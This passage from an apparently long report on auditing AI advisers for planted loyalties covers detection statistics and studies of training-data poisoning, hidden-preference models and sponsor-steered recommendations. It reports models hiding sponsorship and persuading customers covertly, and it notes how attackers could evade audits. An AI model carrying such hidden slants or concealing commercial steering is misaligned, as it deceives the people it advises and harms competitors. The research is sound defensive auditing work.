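| 1 | 18,300 | 223,000 |
| 10 | 7,800 | 22,300 |
| 100 | 3,700 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 220 |

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) prove in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* that, for a very long list of p candidates, the largest deviation is the best statistic if the adviser favours at most about p^(1/4) of them. They also prove that the sum of squares is essentially the best if the adviser favours at least about p^(1/2). For 10,000 candidates, these thresholds are 10 and 100. Between them, a third statistic, higher criticism, does better than both.

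The statistician John Tukey introduced higher criticism in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and proudly finds 11 significant at the 5 per cent level. A senior colleague replies that chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5 per cent level to every level α up to some maximum. With N tests, the score at each level is

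√N × (share of P values at or below α − α)/√(α(1 − α))

and the higher criticism statistic is the highest score at any level. Suppose an audit of 2,000 suppliers gives these results:

| Level α | P values expected by chance | P values found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 112 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 29 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 9 | 5.0 |

If the smallest P value is 0.0003, no supplier passes the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.000025, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure identifies none either. But nine suppliers with P values below 0.001 are too many to attribute to chance. The statistic is at least 5.0, well above the 5 per cent cut-off of about 3.2 that Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, found by simulation for the version they often recommend. The auditor can report that the adviser favours or disfavours some suppliers,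 but not which ones, and can test those nine first with fresh queries.

Higher criticism is the wrong tool for finding a single beneficiary. The recommended version leaves out significance levels below 1/N, where one chance result can dominate, so one very small P value adds less than 1 to any score. The original version includes those levels but has a higher cut-off of about 4.8. A lone P value reaches it only if it is below about 0.04/N, which is slightly stricter than the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/N. A search for one firm or official should therefore rely on the largest deviation, while higher criticism is worth using to look for a faction whose members are unknown.

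*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) shows that higher criticism remains optimal for many kinds of data that don't follow a bell curve. Donoho and Kipnis adapted it to compare two frequency tables, and open questions produce data in this form. Suppose Arden appears x times in the suspect model's answers and y times in an equal number of answers from the reference model. Under the null hypothesis, x is distributed like the number of heads in x + y fair coin tosses. This gives a P value for each supplier, and higher criticism combines these P values.

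Dependence between the tests is a bigger practical worry. Donoho and Jin's review applies the method to a comparison of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia. A simulation that assumed independent, bell-shaped scores gave a P value of about 0.00005, but randomly shuffling the actual data gave about 0.01. An auditor with open answers can likewise shuffle whole answers between the suspect and the reference model many times, recalculating the statistic each time. Keeping each answer intact preserves the links between suppliers who tend to appear in the same answer.

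### Slants confined to a few topics

A model could favour Arden only when the purchase is for a hospital, or only on contracts for spare parts. If the slant is 2 points in 5 per cent of topics and the auditor mixes all topics together, the average slant is 0.1 points. Detecting that takes 1.96 million answers, 400 times the 4,900 needed to detect a slant of 2 points.

Testing each topic separately reduces the number of answers needed. With 20 topics of equal size and a Bonferroni correction, the auditor needs about 9,300 answers per topic, or 187,000 in total. This is still 38 times as many as an auditor who knows where to look would need, but less than a tenth as many as when the topics are mixed. The method works only if the auditor's topics match the attacker's. If the slant covers only a quarter of one topic, the number of answers needed in that topic rises sixteenfold.

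Searching for the beneficiary and the topic together means testing every pairing of the two. With 2,000 candidates and 20 topics, there are 40,000 pairings, and a single round would take about 800 million answers. Wald's test would reduce this to about 80 million, which is still a lot for detecting a slant of 2 points.

The number of queries needed rises so steeply because each slanted answer looks like an ordinary one. Dilution raises it much less when the evidence is distinctive. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) studied gateways that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. They asked for random numbers and strings, which vary in distribution from model to model, and counted the replies that the advertised model would rarely give. With this method, the number of queries needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of diverted requests,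 so detecting a share of 5 per cent takes about 20 times as many queries as detecting a full replacement. Their audit detected a diverted share of 30 per cent with an average power of 0.85, on pairs of models that were different enough to tell apart. A loyal adviser that used some peculiar phrase whenever it favoured Arden would be similarly easy to catch, but an attacker has good reason to avoid that.

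An auditor can use betting to search for the slanted topic without fixing a list in advance. In the framework of Zhou and colleagues, the auditor chooses a group of cases, bets that the system performs badly on it, looks at the result and chooses again. An auditor who sees Arden leading on hospital orders can bet on hospital orders next. Because the auditor places every bet before the answer arrives, the false alarm rate stays within its limit, even though choosing tests based on earlier results would ordinarily raise it. The auditor can also learn that some sufficiently common topic has a problem before being able to tell which one.

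Passing such an audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing certifies a system in the long run only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak topic. They also warn against broad claims when the auditor is weak. Their tests sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations, but so few observations can reveal only a large failure.

### An early detector of hidden advertising

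The same problem arose in recommender systems before language models. Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues (2015) asked in *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations* whether a group of users could discover that a service was mixing unmarked advertisements into their personal recommendations. The users did not know which items were advertisements or how many there were.

The BiAD algorithm needs only yes-or-no feedback from each user on whether a recommendation was good. In each round, every user receives one item, and the algorithm counts how many users so far have received and disliked each item. In round t it adds up the t highest counts and flags the service as biased if the sum passes a threshold. The sum includes more items each round because the number of advertised items is unknown. A service that pushes a few items regardless of taste will have its dislikes concentrated on those items, while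 an unbiased service's mistakes are spread across the whole catalogue.

The difficulty of the search again depends on a logarithm. With m items in the catalogue and n users, the proof of detection requires the share of recommendations that are advertisements to be large compared with (log m)/n. The logarithm arises because the algorithm must allow for every possible set of items, much as the Bonferroni correction allows for every candidate. The proof also requires the advertisements to stand out from the complaints that an honest service would attract.

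In simulations with data from Amazon, Netflix and MovieLens, about 100 users could expose eight advertisements, but these made up 35 to 45 per cent of recommendations, far more than a slant of 2 points.

Average satisfaction was a poor test because recommender systems show some items at random to learn what people like, which lowers satisfaction even when the service is honest. A cut-off on the average rating that worked when the service chose 10 per cent of items at random wrongly flagged an honest service that chose 20 per cent at random. BiAD almost never flagged an honest service at any of the random-selection rates tested.

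BiAD assumes that the advertised items are often bad for the people who receive them. Krishnasamy and colleagues acknowledge that if every advertisement satisfied its recipient, nobody could distinguish it from a genuine recommendation. The purchasing adviser is such a case, since its customers get decent valves. Paired queries avoid the assumption because they test whether the name changed the advice, whether or not the customer is satisfied. BiAD's approach could still be useful for detecting cruder favouritism, because it needs no list of suspects and no reference model. A record of complaints could expose an adviser that keeps sending customers to a few bad suppliers.

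## Telling a planted slant from ordinary favouritism

Most of the tests so far take "no difference between the names" as the null hypothesis. But ordinary favouritism makes that hypothesis false for almost every real candidate. A large enough audit will therefore find a slant toward or against nearly all of them, and the auditor still has to work out whether somebody planted any of these slants.

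Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, found such differences in nearly all their comparisons. In March 2025 they put 2,070 everyday questions to models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and took the top five recommendations from each answer. For eight topics, including hotel chains and universities, they compared the number of American recommendations with the numbers of European and Asian ones. Of the 48 comparisons, 44 showed a significant difference, and 42 of those favoured the United States.

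Equal counts are a crude standard, because American firms may deserve to lead some markets. But market data did not fully explain the pattern. The models recommended mostly American running-shoe brands, although only four of the ten best-selling brands were American. An auditor who relied on the usual null hypothesis might conclude that all three models were secretly built to favour the United States. DeepSeek's model also favoured American entries in most topics, so shared training text is a likelier explanation than a loyalty planted by American developers.

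### The detection floor

Suppose each candidate has its own level of ordinary favouritism, measured in points from an even split, and that these levels follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ. An audit with n single-choice answers adds a chance error with a standard deviation of 50/√n points. Even if nobody planted anything, a candidate's measured slant will then have a standard deviation of

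√(τ² + 2,500/n)

With the same 5 per cent false alarm rate and 80 per cent power as before, the smallest planted slant the auditor can reliably detect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 of these standard deviations:

2.80 × √(τ² + 2,500/n)

More answers shrink the second term but leave τ² unchanged, so the result never falls below the detection floor of 2.80τ. If τ is 3 points, the floor is 8.4 points. Adding scenarios averages out the variation between them but not the effect of Arden's fame, because every scenario involves the same Arden.

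The table shows what happens as an audit grows, with τ fixed at 3 points. The middle column is for the usual test, which ignores ordinary favouritism.

| Answers per candidate | Candidates without a planted slant that the usual test flags | Smallest planted slant detectable after allowing for τ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 36% | 9.5 |
| 4,900 | 65% | 8.6 |
| 100,000 | 92% | 8.4 |
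| No limit | 100% | 8.4 |

Beyond about 5,000 answers, further queries hardly improve detection. To detect a planted slant of 2 points, the auditor would have to reduce τ to 0.7 points.

The floor is an average over candidates, so an attacker can make detection harder by choosing a firm the model already disfavours. With τ at 3 points and unlimited queries, the cut-off is 5.9 points. A firm the model already favours by 3 points crosses it with a planted slant of 2.9 points, but a firm the model disfavours by 3 points needs 8.9. With a planted slant of exactly 3 points, the second firm wins half its comparisons and appears to be treated neutrally.

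A longer list of candidates raises the floor, because the Bonferroni correction moves the cut-off further out:

| Candidates | Floor as a multiple of τ | Floor when τ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 25 | 3.9 | 11.8 |
| 500 | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| 2,000 | 5.1 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 16.2 |

If chance is the only source of error, an auditor can make up for a longer list by running more queries. More queries don't help separate a planted slant from ordinary favouritism, so finding smaller slants requires reducing or predicting the favouritism.

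### What fame does when the offers differ

The 3-point value is only an illustration, and the *Incumbent Advantage* experiments suggest that τ can be much larger on ties. When one real skincare brand competed with nine invented ones on identical terms, it won every trial. To make sure the invented brands were unfamiliar, Chu and Hou had GPT-4o-mini propose 30 names for each of four product categories, then dropped any name that had more than 100 Google results or prompted specific product knowledge in one of the three models they tested.

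They then put one real brand against one invented brand in 2,769 trials and varied the quality of both offers:

| Real brand's offer | Invented brand's offer | Trials in which the models chose the real brand |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 96.6% |
| Bad | Bad | 96.7% |
| Good | Bad | 95.8% |
| Bad | Good | 3.0% |

Brand fame rarely decided the choice except when the products were tied. Chu and Hou found the same preference in ties for charging cables and batteries, where buyers can compare quality more easily. The real brand won all 213 valid trials. The strength of the preference varied between models. When the invented skincare brand had a slightly higher rating, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet only 22 per cent. An auditor therefore can't measure τ on one model and assume it holds for another.

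An audit needs fewer queries when it uses close calls, but fame also influences close calls the most. If a planted slant changes the odds in the same way as fame, both effects grow together there, and the slant is no easier to tell apart from the effect of fame.

Tests in which one supplier's offer is clearly worse can expose a crude planted slant. Being well known is rarely enough to get a clearly worse offer recommended, so a supplier whose worse offers were often recommended would stand out. An attacker can avoid this by planting a preference that only affects the choice between equally good offers.

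### Invented names and matched controls

An auditor can invent two suppliers, describe one as a subsidiary of Arden, and then swap the description between them. Because neither name has a reputation, this is better than replacing only Brevik with an invented supplier, which would measure Arden's whole advantage, including its fame. The subsidiary test assumes that a planted loyalty extends to a subsidiary the model has never heard of, and Arden's fame may still help whichever supplier is described as its subsidiary.

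Comparing a real name with an invented one also assumes that models don't penalise unknown names. Chu and Hou argue that they don't, because an invented brand needed only a small advantage in quality to win, and needed a larger one against Anker cables than against Duracell batteries. This rules out a strong penalty, but not a mild one that matters only when the options are otherwise tied. Also testing Arden against little-known real suppliers would help separate the two explanations.

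Matched controls are real suppliers that resemble Arden in size, country and line of business. The auditor tests them the same way and checks whether Arden's advantage is unusual among them. With only ten controls, their spread is uncertain, so the auditor has to raise the cut-off from 1.96 to about 2.4 standard deviations.

Matching works only as well as the chosen characteristics predict favouritism. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* found a rank correlation of 0.64 between a brand's size and how often three AI systems named it, across 47 brands. If size predicted ordinary favouritism equally well, matching on it would lower the floor from 8.4 points to about 6.5. Of ten business software brands, HubSpot was named most often, although its revenue is less than a tenth of Salesforce's. An auditor who matched on revenue alone might wrongly suspect a planted slant toward HubSpot.

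The auditor should not measure fame by how often the suspect model mentions each supplier. A planted slant could raise Arden's mentions too, and the auditor would then match Arden with more famous firms, which would hide the slant.

### Estimating the null from the results

When an audit covers hundreds of candidates, the results themselves show how widely ordinary favouritism varies. Efron, in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004), proposed using them to estimate an "empirical null". For the purchasing adviser, the method has three steps:

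1. The auditor divides each supplier's deviation from an even split by its standard error, which gives a z-value. If names made no difference, the z-values would follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.
2. The auditor plots all the z-values and fits a bell curve to the central peak, leaving out the tails, where a planted slant would probably appear.
3. The auditor judges each supplier against the fitted curve instead of the theoretical one.

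With τ at 3 points and 4,900 answers per supplier, the fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 4.3. A z-value of 5 would be a one-in-a-million result under the usual null, but about a quarter of suppliers without a planted slant would have z-values at least that far from zero.

Efron shows that hidden influences on the results widen the curve as the sample grows. With enough data, a test using the theoretical null flags every case, while a test using the empirical null still picks out the exceptional ones. In *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, Efron (2008) compares 3,226 genes in two groups of breast cancer patients. Testing with the theoretical null identified 107 genes, and testing with the empirical null identified none. In a comparison of pass rates at 3,748 Californian high schools, the theoretical null gave eight times as many "significant" schools as the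 empirical null, a result that Efron considers untrustworthy.

The empirical null measures the detection floor without lowering it, which helps auditors avoid accusing suppliers that are merely famous. Efron's method assumes a list of more than about 100 cases, of which at most 10 per cent are exceptional. This suits a search for one beneficiary, but if the adviser favours a faction that makes up a third of the list, the faction's firms may widen or shift the fitted curve. An auditor with only 25 suspects would have to test a few hundred other parties to estimate the curve.

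Another assumption is that ordinary favouritism follows a bell curve. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) warns that real null distributions often have heavier tails. Suppose ordinary favouritism follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed curve, scaled to the same standard deviation. With 2,000 candidates and unlimited queries, a Bonferroni cut-off based on the bell curve would flag about six innocent parties in every audit, instead of one in every 20 audits.

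### Subtracting a reference model

A reference model can remove the part of Arden's advantage that comes from fame. If the suspect favours Arden by 7 points and a clean reference model favours it by 5, only 2 points remain to be explained. The benefit depends on how closely ordinary favouritism in the two models agrees. If it varies by τ in both and has a correlation of r between them, the difference has a standard deviation of τ√(2(1 − r)). For τ = 3 points this gives:

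| Correlation between the models | Detection floor (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.97 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 |

Subtraction adds more variation than it removes if the correlation is below 0.5, and detecting a slant of 2 points requires a correlation of about 0.97. An earlier copy of the same model may be that similar. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, the rank correlation between the brands' shares in February and September 2026 was 0.994. But the study requested the same model versions on both dates, so 0.994 is close to the best case and doesn't show how much an ordinary update would change the shares.

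Later training can change which brands a model favours without anyone choosing them, so the suspect's base model is a weaker reference than it appears. *How Language Models Learn Taste* followed three open models through each stage of training. The largest change came with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers marked as better and worse. This stage shifted choices away from market leaders and toward brands such as Brooks running shoes by 11 to 24 points. A search of the relevant requests in 260,000 of one model family's training pairs found only three preferred answers that named one of those brands first. An auditor who subtracted the base model's preferences could easily mistake Brooks for a hidden beneficiary.

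A better reference would be a new model trained with the same recipe on clean data, but usually only the developer can produce one. Any reference also has to be free of the planted slant. A model more closely related to the suspect model shares more of its ordinary favouritism but is also more likely to share its planted slant. If somebody poisoned the original training text, the base model may contain the slant too, and subtracting the base model's favouritism from the suspect model's would remove the evidence.

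### Comparing models from different developers

Banerjee suggests using models from different companies as references for one another. A secret loyalty exists only if somebody installed it, and one principal is unlikely to infiltrate every leading AI company. If Anthropic's model is loyal to a particular person, OpenAI's probably isn't, so a government could give the same work to several companies' models and look for disagreements.

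A single disagreement between models is weak evidence of a small slant. In February, the three systems in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* named the same leading brand in 57 per cent of queries, compared with the 6 per cent expected if each had ignored the question and named its usual favourites. Their favouritism therefore overlaps enough to make comparison useful, but they still did not all agree on about four queries in ten, even though none has a known loyalty. The auditor should compare average slants over many paired queries and use several reference models. If ordinary favouritism has a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of models and τ is 3 points, the floor is 3.8 points with one reference and 3.1 with three, and adding more cannot lower it below 2.7.

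Models from different developers may also share a planted slant. Banerjee acknowledges that the comparison fails if one actor compromises every company, but an attacker might not need to break into any of them if the companies all train on the same poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), researchers used two models to write training data with a hidden preference for a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then trained other "student" models on this data, including models from OpenAI, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. The preference took hold in nearly all combinations of target and student. The results show that a preference can pass between developers' models, but the researchers fine-tuned each student directly on the poisoned data, so they don't show that a few poisoned web pages would be enough.

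A slant can also spread when one model grades another model's training answers. GPT-4o rated the answers in the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model from a different developer. *How Language Models Learn Taste* found that training on these ratings moved Tulu's choices toward GPT-4o's favourite brands by 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 2 to 14. It found no clear effect in the OLMo models, whose training data had no single judge. If a slanted model grades answers for several developers, their models may all inherit some of its slant, and comparing them would then underestimate the slant. For example, if one of three reference models has the full slant, comparing a slanted model with their average shows only two thirds of it.

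Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others. The other companies' weaker models could still choose between valve suppliers, but they might be poor references for harder advice.

### What a confirmed slant leaves open

A slant that survives all these comparisons may still be unintended. The same recommendations could come from a bribed engineer, an accident of preference training or Arden's own marketing. In Chu and Hou's experiments, adding an invented clinical trial to an unknown brand's description made the brand win 73 per cent of otherwise equal comparisons. Models also favour their own developer, but *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that this preference switched to a rival company when instructions identified the model as the rival's.

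A very large slant makes a plant more likely, but how much more likely depends on assumptions that are hard to test in an audit. Suppose τ is 3 points and an audit of 500 suppliers finds one with an advantage of at least 12 points, using enough queries to make chance error negligible. If ordinary favouritism follows a bell curve, it would give at least one supplier an advantage that large in 1.6 per cent of audits. Suppose also that one adviser in 100 has a planted slant, which has an 80 per cent chance of giving its beneficiary an advantage of at least 12 points. Then about one in three advisers with such a result has a planted slant. With the heavier-tailed curve above, the figure is about one in 70.

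A sudden change between versions narrows down when the slant appeared and which training records to examine. It does not prove intent, since preference training can cause such a change by accident. Investigators need evidence from outside the answers, such as altered training data, access logs or a payment to an engineer, to establish who caused a slant and why. Brevik loses the same orders whatever the cause, so an auditor can report the size of the slant and ask the developer to correct it without accusing anyone of planting it.

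## Experiments with a known slant

The result of auditing a commercial adviser can remain uncertain even after careful comparisons with reference models, because nobody outside the developer can check it. Researchers avoid this problem by creating the slant themselves. They know which party the model favours, so they can count how often an audit misses the slant and how often it identifies the wrong party. They can also count false alarms by auditing models without a slant.

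*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models built for this kind of test. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including geopolitical loyalties, and does not disclose it when an auditor asks directly. Audit success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models, so a detection rate from one set of models with planted behaviours may not apply to another.

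### Amplifying a hidden preference

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, a hidden preference for owls and another copy a hidden preference for Fanta. The second copy named Fanta in half of its answers to questions about favourite soft drinks, but hardly ever mentioned it in answers on other subjects.

Two AI auditing agents, Petri and the AuditBench Investigator, then questioned each model in 30 sessions. The agents were told to look for an unusual preference, but not that it concerned animals or drinks. A session counted as a success only if the agent named the exact preference. Petri succeeded in 37 per cent of its sessions with the owl model and 33 per cent with the Fanta model.

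The researchers raised these rates by comparing each suspect with its base model, the version without the hidden preference:

1. The auditor freezes the base model, so that none of its weights can change.
2. The auditor attaches a small trainable prefix, which acts like 16 extra word fragments in front of every prompt.
3. The auditor trains the prefix on 5,000 ordinary prompts, unrelated to owls or Fanta, until the base model's word probabilities resemble the suspect's as closely as possible.
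4. The auditing agent questions this imitation instead of the suspect.

The method relies on the fact that training a preference into a model slightly changes its word probabilities on every prompt. For a word y after a prompt x, the change is

log P(y | x) in the suspect − log P(y | x) in the base model

Part of this change is the preference, which shifts the probability of the same few words in the same direction on many prompts. The rest is a scattered mix of other training effects. According to the researchers' theory, these other effects make the favoured words less likely on unrelated prompts, which hides the preference. The prefix is too small to reproduce the whole change, so it gets closest to the suspect by learning the consistent part. The imitation therefore acquires the preference without the effects that hid it, and mentions owls or Fanta where the suspect would not.

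Measurements on the owl model partly support this explanation. The eight leading components of the change contained 86 per cent of the owl signal but only 51 per cent of the total change, so the preference is concentrated. But if the remaining components had been suppressing the signal, removing them should have left more than 100 per cent of it. The effect of prefix size fits the explanation better, because amplification peaked with a prefix of 16 word fragments and declined with larger prefixes, which are large enough to learn the concealment too.

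The table gives the share of sessions in which each agent named the right preference. The last two columns are for imitations with more trainable weights. One uses LoRA, a common way to adjust a model by training a limited number of extra weights, and the other retrains the whole model.

| Preference and auditing agent | Suspect | Small prefix | LoRA | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls, Petri | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
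| Owls, AuditBench Investigator | 13% | 30% | 6% | 11% |
| Fanta, Petri | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Fanta, AuditBench Investigator | 17% | 67% | 20% | 40% |

The larger imitations also learned to favour Fanta. The LoRA version named it in 70 per cent of answers about soft drinks, more often than the suspect did, but Petri still failed to detect the preference in more than half of its sessions.

Thirty sessions give only rough rates. The 95 per cent interval around Petri's 70 per cent runs from about 52 to 83, and the Investigator's improvement from 13 to 30 per cent could be chance. The sessions are also repeats on the same model, so they show how reliably an agent finds one preference but are weak evidence of how well the method would find others. Petri's rate also rose in a second model family, from a lower starting point. On Qwen3 4B, it went from 12 to 40 per cent for owls and from 8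 to 47 per cent for Fanta.

An auditor needs the suspect model's word probabilities and a copy of the base model to train, which a developer has but an ordinary customer does not. The base model, like any reference model, must also be free of the slant. Talaei and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on preferences that enter a model by other routes.

They also accept that some preferences may be too weak to amplify, but add that preferences this weak are unlikely to affect the model's behaviour. That is too optimistic for advice given on a large scale, where a slant too small to notice can still redirect thousands of orders.

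The Fanta preference was hard to find only because the agents did not know the topic. If the base model names Fanta 5 per cent of the time, an auditor who suspected Fanta could detect the rise to 50 per cent with about 12 answers from each model. Knowing the beneficiary doesn't always help that much. In the experiments by Lamerton and Roger, detection stayed low even with that knowledge.

### Why one positive session proves little

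An auditor could try to make up for an unreliable agent by running it many times and reporting whatever any session finds. If each session has a 37 per cent chance of finding the owl preference, the chance that at least one of ten sessions finds it is 99 per cent.

An appendix to *Distill to Detect* explains why this rule fails when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In about a quarter of the sessions, across both the owl and the Fanta models, the agent reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. In about 60 per cent of those sessions, it reported nothing else. If one session in four reports the nuclear bias, an auditor who accepts any positive session has a 94 per cent chance of reporting it after ten sessions and is almost certain to report it after 30.

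Talaei and colleagues therefore measure how often separate sessions produce the same conclusion. Suppose an auditor reports a preference only if it is identified in at least half of 30 sessions. The auditor would then report the nuclear bias in about 0.3 per cent of audits. Petri would find the real preference in only about 10 per cent of audits of the original owl model, but in about 99 per cent with the amplified version. Amplification therefore makes the stricter rule practical.

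Agreement between sessions could still reflect ordinary favouritism, which the auditor can check by putting the same questions to the base model.

With this check, the auditor can also legitimately use the any-session rule to list suspected slants. If the sessions produce 12 suspicions, the auditor can test each one with fresh queries to both models. With a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, confirming the Fanta preference would take about 20 answers from each model, instead of the 12 needed without the correction.

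The amplification method has a similar problem. Nobody knows in advance which prefix size will work best, so Talaei and colleagues suggest trying five sizes and reporting the strongest signal. If a clean model had a 5 per cent chance of failing the audit at each size, and the results were independent, it would fail at least once about 23 per cent of the time. The paper reports no audits of clean models, so its results give the rate of misses but not of false alarms.

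### Airlines that pay commission

Researchers can also create a slant by telling a model about a sponsor in its instructions. They can then delete that instruction to get a reference model that is identical except for the slant.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 models as booking assistants for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour these airlines. Each customer asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and drew the sponsors at random in every trial so that a model's usual preference for a famous airline could not produce the result.

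Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models steered richer customers toward the sponsor in 64 per cent of cases and poorer customers in 49 per cent. An auditor who tested only scenarios with poorer customers would therefore underestimate the slant.

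Two rewordings of the sponsorship instruction made no significant difference, but instructions about whose interests to serve had large effects, sometimes the opposite of what was intended. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time even when they were instructed to consider only the customer. Companies therefore need to test whether an AI adviser is impartial even if they have instructed it to be.

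In another experiment, the customer asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative. When they did, they did not mention the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average, and Claude 4.5 Opus, which favoured the sponsor least in the first experiment, left it out 98 per cent of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a customer who checked those facts in a single answer would have found no errors.

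Comparing many answers did reveal the slant. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, a model that described flights on their merits would present the sponsored flight as better at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95 per cent of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, and Qwen3 Next in 66 per cent. About 77 such answers are enough to distinguish even 66 per cent from 50 per cent.

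### Drug advertisements

In *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, November 2026), Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether advertising affects medical advice. They gave 33 clinical cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with or without a clearly labelled drug advertisement before each case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35 per cent of responses without the advertisement and 47.6 per cent with it, according to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026).

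According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, a physician's summary of the paper (Jeannot, 2026), the models in the main experiment chose among four drugs, and the advertisement described its product without asking for a recommendation. The effect exceeded 20 points for the three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models in the test showed no clear effect.

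The advertisements mostly changed which of several acceptable drugs a model preferred, so the advice still looked sound. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. Models that wrote out their reasons mentioned the advertisement only 29.9 per cent of the time, but they did repeat its claims. Answers that chose the advertised drug used 52.7 per cent of those claims, compared with 19.4 per cent in other answers. An auditor with a sponsor's marketing material could look for repeated claims, which may be easier to spot than a small change in which drugs a model recommends.

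The study collected 258,559 responses, but they cover only 33 cases, which limits what it shows about medical decisions in general. In four combinations the advertised drug went from 0 to 100 per cent of choices, so the effect varies a lot. If its standard deviation between cases is 25 points, 33 cases can reliably establish only an average effect of about 12 points or more on similar cases, however many times the researchers repeat each one. A study of this size could therefore miss a 2-point shift toward an advertiser's drug.

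### Book buyers who did not notice

A slanted recommendation matters only if people follow it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book from a real Kindle catalogue. Some used a search engine and the others talked to one of five AI models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

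The table shows how often participants chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
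| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing sponsored books first had little effect, but active persuasion tripled the share of sponsored choices. A warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Customers of a purchasing adviser would probably be harder to persuade, since they have more at stake than people choosing a free book.

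When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6 per cent of participants reported any bias. Of the books they identified as beneficiaries, 68 per cent were sponsored, compared with 24 per cent among search users who reported bias, which is close to what guessing would give. An auditor who relied on complaints would receive few reports about the concealed persuasion, and mostly false accusations about the search engine.

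Participants also stood by their choices. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Looking for dissatisfied participants would therefore have been a poor way to detect the slant.

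### How many queries would have exposed the sponsors

The next table uses the earlier formulas to calculate the sample size needed by a tester who suspects the right sponsor, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and 80 per cent power. The last column gives the sample size needed if the promotion had added only 2 points to the sponsor's share.

| Experiment | Share without promotion | Share with promotion | Needed to detect the effect | Needed for a rise of 2 points |
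|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Grok 4.1 Fast | about 0% | 83% | 10 pairs | 390 pairs |
| Flights, GPT-5.1 | about 0% | 50% | 16 pairs | 390 pairs |
| Flights, Claude 4.5 Opus | about 0% | 28% | 28 pairs | 390 pairs |
| Drugs, average of 12 models | 35% | 47.6% | 235 answers with the advertisement and 235 without | 9,000 with and 9,000 without |
| Books, open persuasion | 20% | 61.2% | 9 choices | 3,200 choices |
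| Books, hidden persuasion | 20% | 40.7% | 34 choices | 3,200 choices |
| Books, search ranking | 20% | 22.4% | 2,200 choices | 3,200 choices |

The flight figures assume paired queries that swap the airlines' names. They also assume that an unsponsored adviser would almost never recommend the more expensive flight, and that a sponsored one would always recommend the sponsor's flight when it is cheaper. Under these assumptions, Claude 4.5 Opus would give the sponsor 64 per cent of all picks, a slant of 14 points on the scale used for Arden, and Grok 4.1 Fast would have a slant of about 42 points. An auditor could detect slants this large without first suspecting a particular sponsor. Testing 2,000 possible sponsors for a slant as large as Claude's would take about 70 pairs each, or 280,000 answers, compared with 32 million for a slant of 2 points between equal offers.

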